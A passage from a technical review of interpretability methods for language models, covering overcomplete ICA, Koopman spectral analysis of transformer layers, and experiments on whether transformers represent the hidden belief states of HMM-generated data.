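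Fourth-order methods can recover many more sources by rearranging the fourth-order tensor into a matrix with a row and a column for every pair of coordinates. In this matrix, a direction $a_i$ appears as the table of products $a_i a_i^\top$. These tables have to be linearly independent, and a symmetric $p \times p$ table has $p(p+1)/2$ free entries, so *Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP* (2019) gives this as the most sources its method can recover. With $p = 768$, the limit is 295,296, which is more than the number of latents in any of the Pythia-160M SAEs described above.

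The memory required rises just as steeply. A matrix with 295,296 rows and columns has 87 billion entries and takes up about 350 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. For a model with 2,304 dimensions, such as Gemma 2 2B, the corresponding matrix takes up about 28 terabytes. Finding the directions does not give the feature values either, so one would still need a sparse code like the one an SAE computes.

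Nor does every arrangement below the limit reveal itself to fourth-order methods. Wang and Seigal (2024), in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*, give an exact criterion for when the data determine more directions than dimensions. Meeting such a criterion doesn't make the directions easy to estimate. Take three sources with equal kurtosis $\kappa$ along lines 60 degrees apart in a plane. For a unit vector at angle $\varphi$, the excess kurtosis is proportional to

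$$\cos^4\varphi + \cos^4(\varphi - 60^\circ) + \cos^4(\varphi - 120^\circ) = \tfrac{9}{8},$$

whatever the angle. Rotating all three lines together changes neither the covariance nor the fourth-order averages. With sixth powers the sum does vary, but only by about 10% either side of its mean. *Identifiable but Hard to Estimate* (2026) studies this problem of finding the rotation of equally spaced directions.

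Equally spaced directions matter here because the simplest examples of superposition arrange their features in regular polygons. These features are also never negative, which helps third-order averages identify them. For three features 120 degrees apart, the average cube of the centred data, measured along each direction, peaks at the true directions. A method for activations should probably use third-order averages as well as fourth-order ones.

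### Features that occur together

Independence may be the hardest assumption for a language model to satisfy. A feature for French text and a feature for Paris, for example, probably occur together more often than they would by chance. ICA returns components that are uncorrelated by construction, so if two true features are correlated, it can't return both exactly, however much data it has.

Mild correlation between features need not distort the recovered components much. If two features have a correlation of 0.5, each variable in the closest uncorrelated pair has a correlation of 0.97 with its original feature. If the features have a correlation of 0.9, that figure falls to 0.85. These are best cases, because independent component analysis picks the most non-Gaussian rotation, which may not be the closest one.

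*Beyond independent component analysis* (2025) weakens the independence assumption to pairwise mean independence, which requires only that the value of one source doesn't change the expected value of another. The directions remain generically identifiable. Two sources can have large values at the same time, as long as the value of one doesn't help predict the sign of the other. But the condition still excludes features that tend to occur together, because seeing one raises the expected value of the other.

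Mutually exclusive features violate the independence assumption too. If each date activates exactly one of twelve month features, and all are equally likely, any two have a correlation of only −0.09, but when one is active, the other eleven are not. A single hidden variable with twelve values describes this better, and tensor decomposition can recover it if there are three views that are independent given the month. A language model presumably has features of both kinds, and a researcher would have to tell them apart before choosing a method.

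Sparse dictionaries are more tolerant of dependence between features. The uniqueness theorem of Nelson and colleagues requires features to appear in varied enough combinations, but not to be independent. Features for French text and Paris can meet this condition even though they are correlated, provided each also occurs without the other in suitable combinations.

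## The case for the spectrum of layer-to-layer dynamics

Sparse dictionaries and independent components both rely on assumptions about how features occur in the data. Dhor and Chen instead study how the network transforms an activation from one layer to the next. They treat the forward pass as a dynamical system, with each layer as a time step, and describe each layer by a list of eigenvalues. This method doesn't assume sparsity or independence, and changing coordinates doesn't change the eigenvalues. It does make other assumptions, which real models meet only roughly.

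### A forward pass as a dynamical system

Let $x_\ell$ be the residual stream at a single token position after $\ell$ layers, and let $u_\ell$ be the vector that the next attention step adds to it. Dhor and Chen write the next state as $x_{\ell+1} = F(x_\ell, u_\ell)$, where $F$ adds the attention vector and then the output of the MLP. They treat $u_\ell$ as an outside input because attention brings in information from other positions.

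The map $F$ is nonlinear, so it has no eigenvalues in the usual sense. The Koopman operator, which Bernard Koopman proposed in the 1930s, gets around this by acting on functions of the state. Leaving out the input for now, it turns a function $\psi$ into

$$(\mathcal{K}\psi)(x) = \psi(F(x)),$$

which is the value $\psi$ will have one step later. The operator is linear, because the later value of a sum of two functions is the sum of their later values. The drawback is that it acts on an infinite-dimensional space of functions.

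Sometimes a few functions are enough. Suppose that $x$ becomes $0.9x$ at each step, and $y$ becomes $0.5y + x^2$. The rule is nonlinear, but $x^2$ simply becomes $0.81x^2$, so the three functions $x$, $y$ and $x^2$ evolve linearly:

$$\begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \\ x^2 \end{pmatrix} \to \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.81 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \\ x^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

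The eigenvalues are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.81. A quantity persists from step to step if its eigenvalue is close to 1, fades if the eigenvalue is smaller, and grows if it is larger. Complex eigenvalues indicate rotation.

The span of these three functions is invariant, meaning that one step later each function is still a weighted sum of the same three. Most finite sets of functions lack this property, and adding more functions can increase the error. *Koopman operator theory*, a tutorial by Mezić, Cortés and colleagues (2026), gives an example with two variables. The span of $1$, $x_1$ and $x_1^2$ is exactly invariant. Adding $x_2$ gives a worst-case relative error of 4.8%, and adding $x_2^2$ as well raises it to 82.3%.

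### Estimating the eigenvalues

For a transformer, someone has to choose the functions. Dhor and Chen combine the leading principal directions of the activations with sines and cosines of random projections, usually 32 functions in all. They whiten these, so that the functions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Writing $\Psi(x)$ for the list of function values, they run text through the model, record $M$ transitions across one layer, and solve the least-squares problem

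$$\min_{A,B}\ \sum_{i=1}^{M} \left\| \Psi(x_{\ell+1}^{(i)}) - A\,\Psi(x_\ell^{(i)}) - B\,u_\ell^{(i)} \right\|^2 .$$

Each layer has its own matrix $A$, whose eigenvalues are the layer's spectrum and whose eigenvectors are the Koopman modes. On GPT-2 small, separate matrices had a relative error of 0.263 on new transitions, compared with 0.433 for a single matrix shared by all layers.

The theory rests on three main assumptions. Invariance means the chosen functions evolve among themselves, whatever the attention input. Persistent excitation means the attention inputs vary in every direction, since otherwise the data would not be enough to estimate the response to some of them. Spectral separation means the eigenvalues of the true matrix are all at least some gap $\Delta$ apart.

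Excitation is a problem in the full space because the attention inputs vary mainly in a few directions. On Qwen3-8B-Base, their effective rank is only 10.8 in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Dhor and Chen therefore keep only the 64 leading directions of the input, which also prevents the regression from having nearly as many unknowns as samples.

### Uniqueness, error rate and lower bound

The uniqueness theorem assumes that the functions are linearly independent, that their span is invariant, and that the attention input is uncorrelated with the state. Under these assumptions, exactly one matrix $A$ gives the functions' next values, averaged over attention inputs. Changing the basis of the span replaces $A$ with a similar matrix, which has the same eigenvalues. These are also eigenvalues of the full Koopman operator (averaged over inputs), so they aren't artefacts of using finitely many functions.

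The main theorem bounds the error of the estimate. For large enough $M$, one can match the estimated eigenvalues $\hat\lambda_k$ to the true ones so that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\max_k \left|\hat\lambda_k - \lambda_{\pi(k)}\right| \;\le\; \frac{C\,\kappa}{\eta}\sqrt{\frac{N + \log(1/\delta)}{M}} .$$

Here $N$ is the number of functions, $\pi$ is the matching, and $\eta$ is small when the functions are nearly redundant. The condition number $\kappa$ is 1 when the eigenvectors of $A$ are perpendicular and grows as the angles between them shrink. $C$ depends on the size of $A$ and on how heavy the tails of the data are. Quadrupling the amount of data halves the bound.

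The proof has three steps. Averages of products converge at the rate $1/\sqrt{M}$, the least-squares matrix therefore converges at the same rate, and a classical theorem limits how far a small change in a matrix can move its eigenvalues. The bound for eigenvectors has the same rate but contains an extra factor of $\kappa/\Delta$, because when two eigenvalues are nearly equal, a small change in the matrix can rotate their eigenvectors a lot.

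A second version of the theorem drops the separation assumption for the eigenvalues, but its error bound is up to $2N-1$ times as large. Dropping the assumption greatly reduces the data required. Dhor and Chen estimate that GPT-2 small needs about $10^7$ samples for the eigenvalue guarantee without separation and about $6 \times 10^{16}$ for the eigenvector guarantee. These figures are rough because the theory leaves a constant unspecified, but collecting $10^{16}$ samples is infeasible.

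Dhor and Chen say that, to their knowledge, this is the first identifiability theorem for a basic object of this kind of interpretability. Whether it is the first depends on what counts as such a theorem. Uniqueness theorems for sparse dictionaries are older, and *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* proves that steering vectors, the directions researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour, are not identifiable in general but can become so under assumptions such as independence, sparsity or consistency across layers. The statistics aren't new either. Mezić and colleagues review earlier finite-sample bounds for the same family of estimators, and Dhor and Chen, whose contribution is to assemble the ingredients of their proof for transformers, describe those ingredients as classical.

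They also prove that no estimator can make the worst-case expected error shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{M}$, because two matrices whose eigenvalues differ by about that much produce data too similar to tell apart. However, the proof adds independent Gaussian noise to every transition. A trained network has no such noise, since the same state and attention input always give the same next state. If the linear fit were exact, 96 suitable samples would determine $A$ and $B$ for 32 functions and 64 input directions. Mezić and colleagues likewise note that an invariant set of functions needs only a limited number of samples.

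In practice the fit is not exact, partly because of attention. If an input $u$ changes $x$ to $0.9x + u$, then $x^2$ becomes $0.81x^2 + 1.8xu + u^2$. Neither $A$, which acts only on the state, nor $B$, which acts linearly on the input alone, can represent the product $xu$. The dynamics that the fit misses act as the noise, which averages out at the $1/\sqrt{M}$ rate.

### Convergence on three pretrained models

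Nobody knows the true eigenvalues for a real model, so Dhor and Chen measured agreement between samples. They split the transitions into two halves drawn from different texts, estimated the spectrum from each half, matched the eigenvalues, and took the largest difference within any matched pair. The theory predicts that this difference shrinks as $M^{-0.5}$.

| Model | Exponent, chosen functions | Exponent, random directions | Relative error of the fit, chosen functions |
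|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 small | −0.286 | −0.290 | 0.301 |
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.329 | −0.240 | 0.177 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | −0.506 | −0.406 | 0.154 |

The difference shrank with more data on all three models, but only Qwen reached the predicted rate. At an exponent of −0.286, halving the difference takes about 11 times as much data, instead of the predicted four. Qwen's exponent of −0.506 is for the worst-matched eigenvalue, which the theorem bounds. Its median difference shrank more slowly, with an exponent of −0.338.

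Dhor and Chen looked for the cause of the slow rates. Neither taking fewer tokens from each document nor using an estimator designed for heavy-tailed data made a clear difference. They favour the explanation that the samples were too small relative to the theoretical threshold. The exponent tends to get closer to −0.5 as the sample grows relative to the threshold, but the rank correlation is weak (−0.28). Qwen reached the predicted rate with a sample less than a quarter of its threshold, while GPT-2 with random directions stayed at −0.290 with a sample three times its threshold. Using fewer functions helped more reliably on the two smaller models. The exponent for GPT-2 was −0.504 with eight functions and −0.239 with 128.

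Agreement between halves is good evidence that the estimate is converging, but only weak evidence that the functions are invariant. A regression on fixed functions normally converges as the data grow, even if the functions miss part of the dynamics. In that case both halves have the same bias, so comparing them can't reveal it. Random directions also gave convergent spectra, although they fit worse on every model.

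### High-variance directions and dynamical modes

A matrix is normal if it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. Dhor and Chen prove that if $A$ is not normal, its eigenvectors, or modes, cannot all coincide with the principal directions of the states it produces. Principal directions are perpendicular, so if they were all eigenvectors of $A$, then $A$ would be normal. The theorem also assumes that the eigenvalues are distinct and smaller than 1 in absolute value, and that the inputs behave like white noise.

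For example, take the matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

and add independent noise of variance one to both coordinates at every step. The modes point along $(1, 0)$ and $(1, -0.4)$, only 22 degrees apart. In the long run the two coordinates have variances of 23.8 and 1.33 and a covariance of 1.21. The direction of greatest variance is then about 3 degrees from the first mode, but the direction of least variance is 65 degrees from the nearest mode.

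In this example $\kappa$ is about 5. On the three pretrained models it ranged from 38 to 495. Dhor and Chen calculate that in a matrix of the same form with $\kappa \approx 500$, the angle, again for the direction of *least* variance, reaches 89.7 degrees. In these matrices, the direction of greatest variance gets closer to a mode as $\kappa$ grows. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that the leading principal directions, which researchers usually look at first, are far from the modes.

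Normality, unlike the eigenvalues, also depends on the coordinates. Any matrix with a full set of eigenvectors becomes diagonal, and therefore normal, with those eigenvectors as axes. The measured values of $\kappa$ describe the matrix in the coordinates that Dhor and Chen chose. They acknowledge that the theorem concerns the fitted linear system and does not literally model their experiments with raw activations.

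Dhor and Chen's main experiment uses indirect-object identification, a task that interpretability researchers have studied in detail in GPT-2 small. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should prefer "Mary" to "John". Using 4,096 such prompts and 128 functions, they removed selected directions from the residual stream at layer 9 and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. Removing eight principal directions eliminated 60% of it, compared with 25% for eight Koopman modes. With 32 directions, the figures were 67% and 41%. Removing random directions never eliminated more than 7%.

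The modes also aligned poorly with the known circuit. For the attention heads that copy the correct name, 96 of the 128 modes gave an alignment score of only 0.260, compared with 0.125 for a random subspace. The modes are directions in a space of functions, so converting them to directions in the residual stream requires a fitted linear map, and errors in that map could have lowered the score. Its median relative error was 0.231, which is substantial but probably too small to explain the whole result.

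The choice of modes was also unstable. Dhor and Chen took the 16 modes that contributed most to the task and compared the subspaces they spanned across independent samples of text. The median agreement was only 0.290. The theory's guarantee for eigenvectors doesn't apply here, because it requires far more data than anyone has. A researcher who wants to name the directions behind a behaviour would face much the same problem as with separately trained SAEs.

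Dhor and Chen tested whether the modes are better at tracking what passes from layer to layer. They predicted later activations from a few directions of an earlier one and scored the predictions on a scale where 0 is the best possible predictor of that size and 1 is a random subspace. Principal directions beat the modes by 0.48 one layer later and by 0.12 nine layers later. Their advantage is therefore mostly limited to nearby layers, but the modes never overtook them.

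### Invariance as a test for sparse autoencoders

SAE training doesn't reward invariance. Dhor and Chen conclude that the differences between separately trained SAEs are a structural result of the objective, which tuning can't remove. The objective may plausibly cause these differences, but their theorem doesn't prove that it does. Invariance is a sufficient condition for identifying a spectrum, so its absence shows only that this particular guarantee doesn't apply. Nelson and colleagues' theorem shows that a sparse dictionary can be identified without reference to the next layer. Even an invariant span wouldn't determine the individual directions, because every basis for it gives the same eigenvalues.

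The measurements also depend on the method. Dhor and Chen selected the 32 most frequently active features from each public SAE, whitened them, and measured how well a linear map predicted their values at the next layer. The relative error was 0.636 on GPT-2 small, 0.544 on Gemma and 0.524 on Qwen. These errors were two to three and a half times those of their own functions, and also higher than those of random directions.

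Choosing features by variance instead reversed the result. Across models, layers and numbers of features, the median ratio of SAE error to the error of the paper's own functions was 2.05 with features selected by frequency and 0.70 with features selected by variance. The preregistered criterion was that SAE features should do worse than random directions, and random directions worse than the paper's functions, with clear separation in at least 80% of cases. This held in 49% of 75 cases. The paper reports the failure and limits its claim to the most frequently active features. The test is also a narrow one for an SAE, because 32 features out of tens of thousands could fail to predict their own next values even if the full set were invariant.

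Training an SAE to be more invariant is a stronger test. Dhor and Chen added to the usual SAE loss a penalty on the error of predicting the SAE's next-layer coefficients:

$$\gamma\,\big\|\Psi_D(F(x,u)) - A_D\Psi_D(x) - B_D u\big\|^2,$$

where $\Psi_D(x)$ is the list of SAE coefficients for activation $x$, and training also learns $A_D$ and $B_D$. They trained TopK SAEs with 3,072 features on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, using three seeds for each value of $\gamma$. TopK fixes the number of active features (32 here), so the penalty couldn't gain anything by making the codes denser.

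| Measure | $\gamma = 0$ | $\gamma = 1$ |
|---|---:|---:|
| Invariance error | 0.438 | 0.333 |
| Distance between spectra from two halves of the data | 0.0170 | 0.0101 |
| Share of variance not reconstructed | 0.222 | 0.255 |
| Share of features ever active | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Similarity of features between seeds | 0.526 | 0.428 |

The penalty reduced the distance between spectra by 41%, which supports the claim that invariance helps identify the spectrum. But the features of separately trained SAEs became less alike. That is a failure for anyone who wants a reproducible dictionary, and Dhor and Chen say that the penalty is not a ready-made fix. At $\gamma = 10$ the dictionary collapsed, with only 4% of its features still active.

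### Does the spectrum belong to the model?

Dhor and Chen call the spectrum intrinsic to the model, but their uniqueness theorem describes it as an invariant of the model together with the span of the chosen functions. The spectrum therefore depends on which functions are chosen, even when their span is exactly invariant under the dynamics. If $x$ becomes $0.9x$ at every step, the single function $x$ gives the spectrum {0.9}, the pair $x, x^2$ gives {0.9, 0.81}, and the pair $x^2, x^3$ gives {0.81, 0.729}. All three spans are invariant and all three spectra are correct. More generally, as Mezić and colleagues show, multiplying two eigenfunctions gives another eigenfunction whose eigenvalue is the product of theirs, so a researcher can add eigenvalues to the spectrum without learning anything new about the system.

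When invariance is only approximate, some eigenvalues may not belong to the system. *Avoiding spectral pollution for transfer operators using residuals* (2025) explains that finite approximations can contain spurious eigenvalues and miss real ones. According to Mezić and colleagues, the spurious ones depend on the choice of functions and the distribution of the data. More data doesn't fix this, and Dhor and Chen accept that approximate invariance adds a bias that remains at any sample size.

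The method in *Residual Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2022) is a partial remedy. It checks how well each candidate eigenfunction obeys its own eigenvalue equation on the data, and discards those with large errors. Kim, Taniguchi and colleagues use such a filter on transformer layers in *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability* (2026). Dhor and Chen keep every eigenvalue in their comparisons.

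The eigenvalues also depend on how attention is treated, and more than one treatment is reasonable. Suppose the next state is $0.5x + u$, where $x$ is the current state and the attention input $u$ is $0.4x$ plus something unrelated to $x$. The eigenvalue is 0.5 if all of attention counts as an outside input, but 0.9 if the part predictable from $x$ counts as the layer's response to its own state.

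Real attention inputs depend on the state, because the network computes them from the residual stream, whereas the uniqueness theorem assumes the two are uncorrelated. The largest correlation between a combination of the functions and a combination of the inputs was 0.82 on GPT-2 small, 0.96 on Gemma and 0.95 on Qwen, although overall the state explained only 8% to 22% of the variance in the input. When Dhor and Chen removed the part of the input that the state predicts before fitting, the spectrum moved five to nine times as much as they would expect from sampling alone. By a standard property of regression, removing that part gives the same $A$ as leaving attention out of the fit, which is what Kim and colleagues do. Dhor and Chen call the choice of whether to remove it the sharpest open modelling question in their framework.

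Different texts can also change the fitted map. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* fits one matrix across all layers for each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. The subspaces spanned by the 50 strongest modes differ enough between subjects to identify them, whereas exactly invariant functions would give the same matrix for every subject. On Qwen2.5-3B, the subspaces fitted to two halves of a subject's prompts were each other's nearest match 97% of the time. Dhor and Chen used a single corpus, WikiText-103, for all of their spectra, so they don't know how much the eigenvalues would change on code or dialogue.

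One of their checks is weaker evidence for an intrinsic spectrum than it first appears. The residual stream gets longer with depth, and when they added the logarithm of its length to the functions, the largest growing eigenvalue was close to the measured growth per layer on all three models (on GPT-2 small, 1.137 against 1.111). It's unclear why adding the logarithm should produce this match, because multiplying a length by 1.111 only adds a constant to its logarithm. The function with an eigenvalue of 1.111 would be the length itself. Eigenvalues above 1 also violate a condition of the theorem about principal directions.

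The most direct test compared models. The theory implies that two models with the same spectrum respond equivalently to small interventions within the chosen functions. Dhor and Chen declared two models different if their spectra differed by more than the spectra from two halves of one model's data. This rule separated all 36 pairs from different model families and all nine pairs of seed replicas. The nine pairs came from comparing, at three depths, three copies of Pythia-160M that differed only in their random starting weights.

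Dhor and Chen attribute this failure to the functions, which they fit separately to each model and which are only approximately invariant. The replicas might also have learned different dynamics, and the test can't distinguish these explanations. The spectra still contain some information about the architecture. Replicas were usually closer to each other than to models from different families, and at middle depth a distance based on averages ranked the replica pair as closer 97% of the time. The spectrum is therefore a promising way to compare models, provided the comparison includes replicas as a baseline.

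### Identifiable but not legible?

Dhor and Chen conclude that the identifiable object and the legible object differ. Their experiments support a version of this. Eigenvalues were reproducible to a measurable degree, while the modes were unstable and explained a known behaviour less well than principal directions did. But the theorem about principal directions is weaker support than it seems, because it compares two sets of axes without measuring legibility, and people can't necessarily understand a direction just because it has high variance.

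The topic fingerprints suggest that groups of modes can be partly interpretable. In *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, a subject's nearest neighbour belonged to the same broad category, such as the humanities, 72% of the time, compared with 24% by chance. Single modes carried little of this information. With one mode per subject, overlap with an independent measure of similarity between subjects was 0.19, near the chance level of 0.16. With 50 modes, it was 0.75. The paper doesn't test interventions on the modes. It also doesn't compare the fingerprints with simpler ones, such as the average activation for each subject, so their success may not depend on the dynamics.

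Even the usual reading of an eigenvalue needs care in a transformer. Dhor and Chen give a formula in which a small change to the state along a mode with eigenvalue $\lambda$ grows or shrinks by a factor of $\lambda^k$ over $k$ layers. This requires every layer to have the same matrix, and their own measurements show that neighbouring layers have different spectra. The eigenvalues of separate layers do not generally determine what happens when one follows another. For instance,

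$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both matrices on the left have only zero eigenvalues, but together they preserve the second coordinate. Dhor and Chen have not yet tested whether their formula predicts the effects of interventions on a real model.

A spectrum can be useful even if researchers can't interpret it. Kim and colleagues computed layer spectra for transformers before training and measured the share of eigenvalues with absolute value close to 1. Ranking runs by this share placed those that later diverged above stable ones 99.5% of the time. In a difficult setting with high learning rates and no normalisation layers, penalising the eigenvalues during training cut the rate of divergence from 66.7% to 12.5%. Because the initial spectra predicted divergence before the networks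 had learned anything, an informative spectrum does not prove that a network has learned latent variables. Researchers would have to compare a trained model with an untrained copy to find out which eigenvalues reflect training, but Dhor and Chen tested only trained models.

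## Do small transformers hold the hidden states of their training data?

A spectral method is useful on activations only if a linear map can read a predictive state from them. Small transformers are good for checking this because a researcher can train them on data from a known HMM and calculate the correct belief state after every token.

### The Mess3 experiment

Shai and colleagues began this line of work in 2024 with a process called Mess3. It has three hidden states and three tokens, and each state favours a different token. A belief about the three states is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. Each new token squeezes the triangle of possible beliefs into a smaller region, so over many tokens the beliefs form a fractal, with clusters inside clusters.

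After training a transformer to predict the next token, they recorded the final residual-stream activation $a$ (64 numbers) for every input sequence and calculated the exact belief $b$. Least squares then gave the best matrix $W$ and vector $c$ in

$$b \approx W a + c .$$

Plotting $Wa + c$ reproduced the fractal. A regression from 64 dimensions to a triangle could overfit, so the experiment included controls. A map fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When the beliefs were assigned to the wrong inputs, the regression sent every activation to the middle of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training.

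One weakness of Mess3 as a test is that, with three tokens and three states, the next-token probabilities determine the belief, so the network might be storing only what it needs for its next output. Even then, the linear fit would not be guaranteed, because the output layer needs the logarithms of those probabilities, which are not a linear function of the belief.

The second process, Random-Random-XOR, avoids this problem. It emits two random bits, then a 0 if they match or a 1 if they differ, and repeats. There are 36 possible belief states, many with the same next-token probabilities. A regression on all layers together recovered the beliefs, though no single layer held them. Distances between the recovered points agreed well with distances between true beliefs ($R^2$, the share of variance explained, was 0.95) and poorly with distances between next-token probabilities (0.31). The transformer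 therefore keeps information that is useful only for predicting tokens after the next one.

This process would also be difficult for a spectral method. Neighbouring symbols are independent, so the pair matrix of Hsu and colleagues has rank one and their basic algorithm would find no hidden structure. Separating all five hidden states requires pasts and futures that are each at least four symbols long. Anyone using activations from only one layer could also miss part of the state.

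These experiments support the idea of a predictive state space, but they don't show that the network uses the hidden states as its axes, because a linear fit can't single out one set of axes.

### How attention approximates a belief update

Bayes' rule updates a belief one token at a time, whereas an attention layer processes all positions in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how a one-layer transformer deals with this on Mess3. Its attention step adds a separate correction for each past token $x_s$:

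$$\hat b = \pi + \sum_{s} \left[\Pr(\text{current state} \mid x_s) - \pi\right].$$

Each term is the change that one token would cause if it were the only one observed. In the two-state HMM used earlier, the terms for three c's in a row are 0.123, 0.086 and 0.060, starting with the latest. Adding them to the first state's starting probability of 0.667 gives 0.936, but the exact belief is 0.852. The sum counts overlapping evidence more than once and exceeds 1 after five c's, so it needs a correction. In the trained transformers, the activations after attention formed a different fractal from the belief fractal, and the activations after the MLP closely matched the belief fractal.

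The corrections in the example shrink by a factor of 0.7 per step, which is the second eigenvalue of $T$. Piotrowski and colleagues found the same relationship in the attention weights. For one version of Mess3, the eigenvalue is 0.55, and the weight on a past token fell by about that factor with each extra token of distance. Some versions have a negative eigenvalue, so a token's influence alternates in sign. Attention weights can't be negative, so the theory predicts that in these cases several heads together produce the alternating pattern.

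Spectral methods could help here. Summing the operators that Hsu and colleagues learn for each symbol gives a matrix with the same eigenvalues as $T$. One could therefore estimate the eigenvalue from token counts and use it to predict the attention pattern without knowing the hidden states.

Piotrowski and colleagues also saw both fractals using principal component analysis, which doesn't use the true beliefs, though in some cases they had to rotate the result slightly. So the belief state of a single simple process is easy to find, because it accounts for most of the variance.

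### Several hidden processes at once

Text presumably has many hidden variables. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, ran five independent processes side by side and gave every combination of their outputs its own token, 432 in all. Three of the processes were versions of Mess3, and two were versions of the Bloch Walk, a process of Jaeger's more general kind, whose state is not a list of hidden-state probabilities. Each process has a three-dimensional state. Tracking every combination of states takes $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions, but tracking the five processes separately takes only 10.

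Eleven dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the trained transformer's activations, compared with about 100 before training. The five processes occupied nearly perpendicular subspaces. A wider model with ample room for all 242 dimensions gave similar results.

The network tended to track the processes separately even when doing so lost information. In another experiment, Shai and colleagues replaced some tokens with random ones, which makes the correct beliefs about the five processes depend on each other. With 20% noise, the network still ended up with a representation close to the separate one. With more noise, its representation first shrank to about ten dimensions, then expanded later in training.

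This result is encouraging for interpretability in general but less so for the linear theory of predictive states. The probabilities of independent processes multiply, so the Hankel matrix of the combined process has rank 243. A linear predictive state therefore needs 243 numbers, while the network needs only about ten because it updates them nonlinearly.

*Beliefs in feedback*, from November 2026, extends the result to agents that react to each other. It proves that the beliefs about two such agents still separate if the tokens show what both agents do. A linear probe recovered both beliefs with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992. Replacing the belief about one agent with a belief from another sequence moved the network's prediction about 98% of the way to the correct new prediction, although this steering did not work for every process tested. In a version of the game "telephone" with three to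 five agents, the number of dimensions the network used was within one of the number predicted for separate beliefs.

Hiding one agent's actions increased the average number of dimensions from 16 to 27, because the beliefs no longer separate. Ordinary text also leaves out much information, so this result may matter more for language models than the cleaner results do.

The same experiments raise a difficulty for SAEs, which look for directions that are usually inactive. A belief about a process almost always has some value, so the activations fill their subspace densely. *The geometry of nonergodic composition* suggests how activations could be both sparse and dense. For data from many sources, it predicts that the geometry for each source grows or shrinks with the evidence that the current text comes from that source, so most sources would contribute little at any moment. A transformer trained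 on such a mixture did form the predicted geometry, which is sparse across subspaces and dense within them.

### A hidden variable planted in ordinary text

All of these networks learned artificial languages. To get closer to real text, Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added a hidden variable to the output of Gemma-2-2B. The variable has eight values arranged in a ring. At each token it keeps its value with probability 0.95 and otherwise moves to one of the two neighbouring values. Each value corresponds to one direction from a public SAE, chosen to be unrelated to the other seven. Jerpelea added the current value's direction to Gemma's residual stream as the model generated text. This produced about 102 million tokens of fairly ordinary text.

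He then trained a 110-million-parameter transformer on the text alone. An ideal observer who knows the ring and can run Gemma with each of the eight directions can compute the exact belief about the variable. A linear probe recovered that belief from the small transformer with an $R^2$ of 0.49. The probe's best guess at the current value was right 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer.

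The two control models weaken this result. One was trained on text that Gemma wrote without the added directions. Its activations did not contain the belief, although the probe still guessed the current value better than chance. The other was trained on text with the same eight directions, but the variable jumped to any other value with equal probability instead of moving around the ring. This second control reached an $R^2$ of 0.41 on the ring text, so most of the probe's success comes from identifying which direction is affecting the current passage, which doesn't require information about the ring. Jerpelea attributes the remaining 0.08 to the original model having learned how the variable moves around the ring. This explanation is supported by the fact that the difference disappeared on the part of each document before the variable first changed, where that information doesn't help.

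The arrangement of the eight values is stronger evidence. Jerpelea averaged the activations for each value, using only tokens before the first change to exclude traces of previous values. A circle in the order of the ring explained 38% of the variance between these averages. Of the 2,520 ways to arrange eight values on a ring, the true one fitted best. In both controls it ranked near the middle. Neighbouring values have similar futures, so a model that learns predictive states should place them close together.

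The study covers only one ring and one set of directions, includes no interventions, and started from known beliefs. But the same text could serve as a test for unsupervised methods, since it has a known hidden variable among the unknown ones.

### What pretrained models do with HMM sequences

Large language models can predict HMM sequences that appear in their prompts, without further training. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn Hidden Markov Models In-context* (2025) reports that the models' accuracy improves with context length much as that of spectral learning does, and offers spectral learning as a possible explanation.

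*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (July 2026) tested the idea on 12 models and 75 HMMs. Comparing predictions ruled out expectation maximisation but left three candidates, which were spectral learning and two n-gram predictors. The n-gram predictors use only the last few symbols, and one combines them linearly while the other does so nonlinearly. None of the three candidates matched the models in every case.

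The researchers then intervened on activations in Qwen3-1.7B. For each candidate algorithm, they fitted a probe to the state the algorithm would have after the same symbols. They then changed the activation so that the probe's output matched the state for a different sequence, and checked whether Qwen's prediction changed accordingly. When the latest symbol nearly revealed the hidden state, interventions based on any of the candidates worked well. When the symbols were noisy and the hidden state changed slowly, the n-gram state had a clearly stronger effect than the spectral one. There, Qwen's predictions matched those of a linear n-gram predictor from about the 64th symbol, while the spectral predictor was still behind after 4,096 symbols.

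Based on its behaviour alone, the model could therefore be using spectral learning, but the interventions favour n-grams. This doesn't rule out using spectral methods to study the model. Using them requires the predictive state to be present in the activations, whichever algorithm produced it.

Showing that a model represents a belief is easier than showing that the model uses it. In OLMo-2-1B, a probe recovered the exact belief accurately, but replacing the entire activation did not change the prediction as expected. In Qwen, the belief was also readable in the first few layers, but it affected the prediction as expected only in later layers.

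Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave six open models sequences of 20,000 tokens from 40 HMMs, which they chose partly because the models predict them well. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99, while probes fitted to shuffled or random beliefs failed. Writing a correct belief into the relevant subspace largely preserved prediction quality, while writing in an unrelated belief reduced it.

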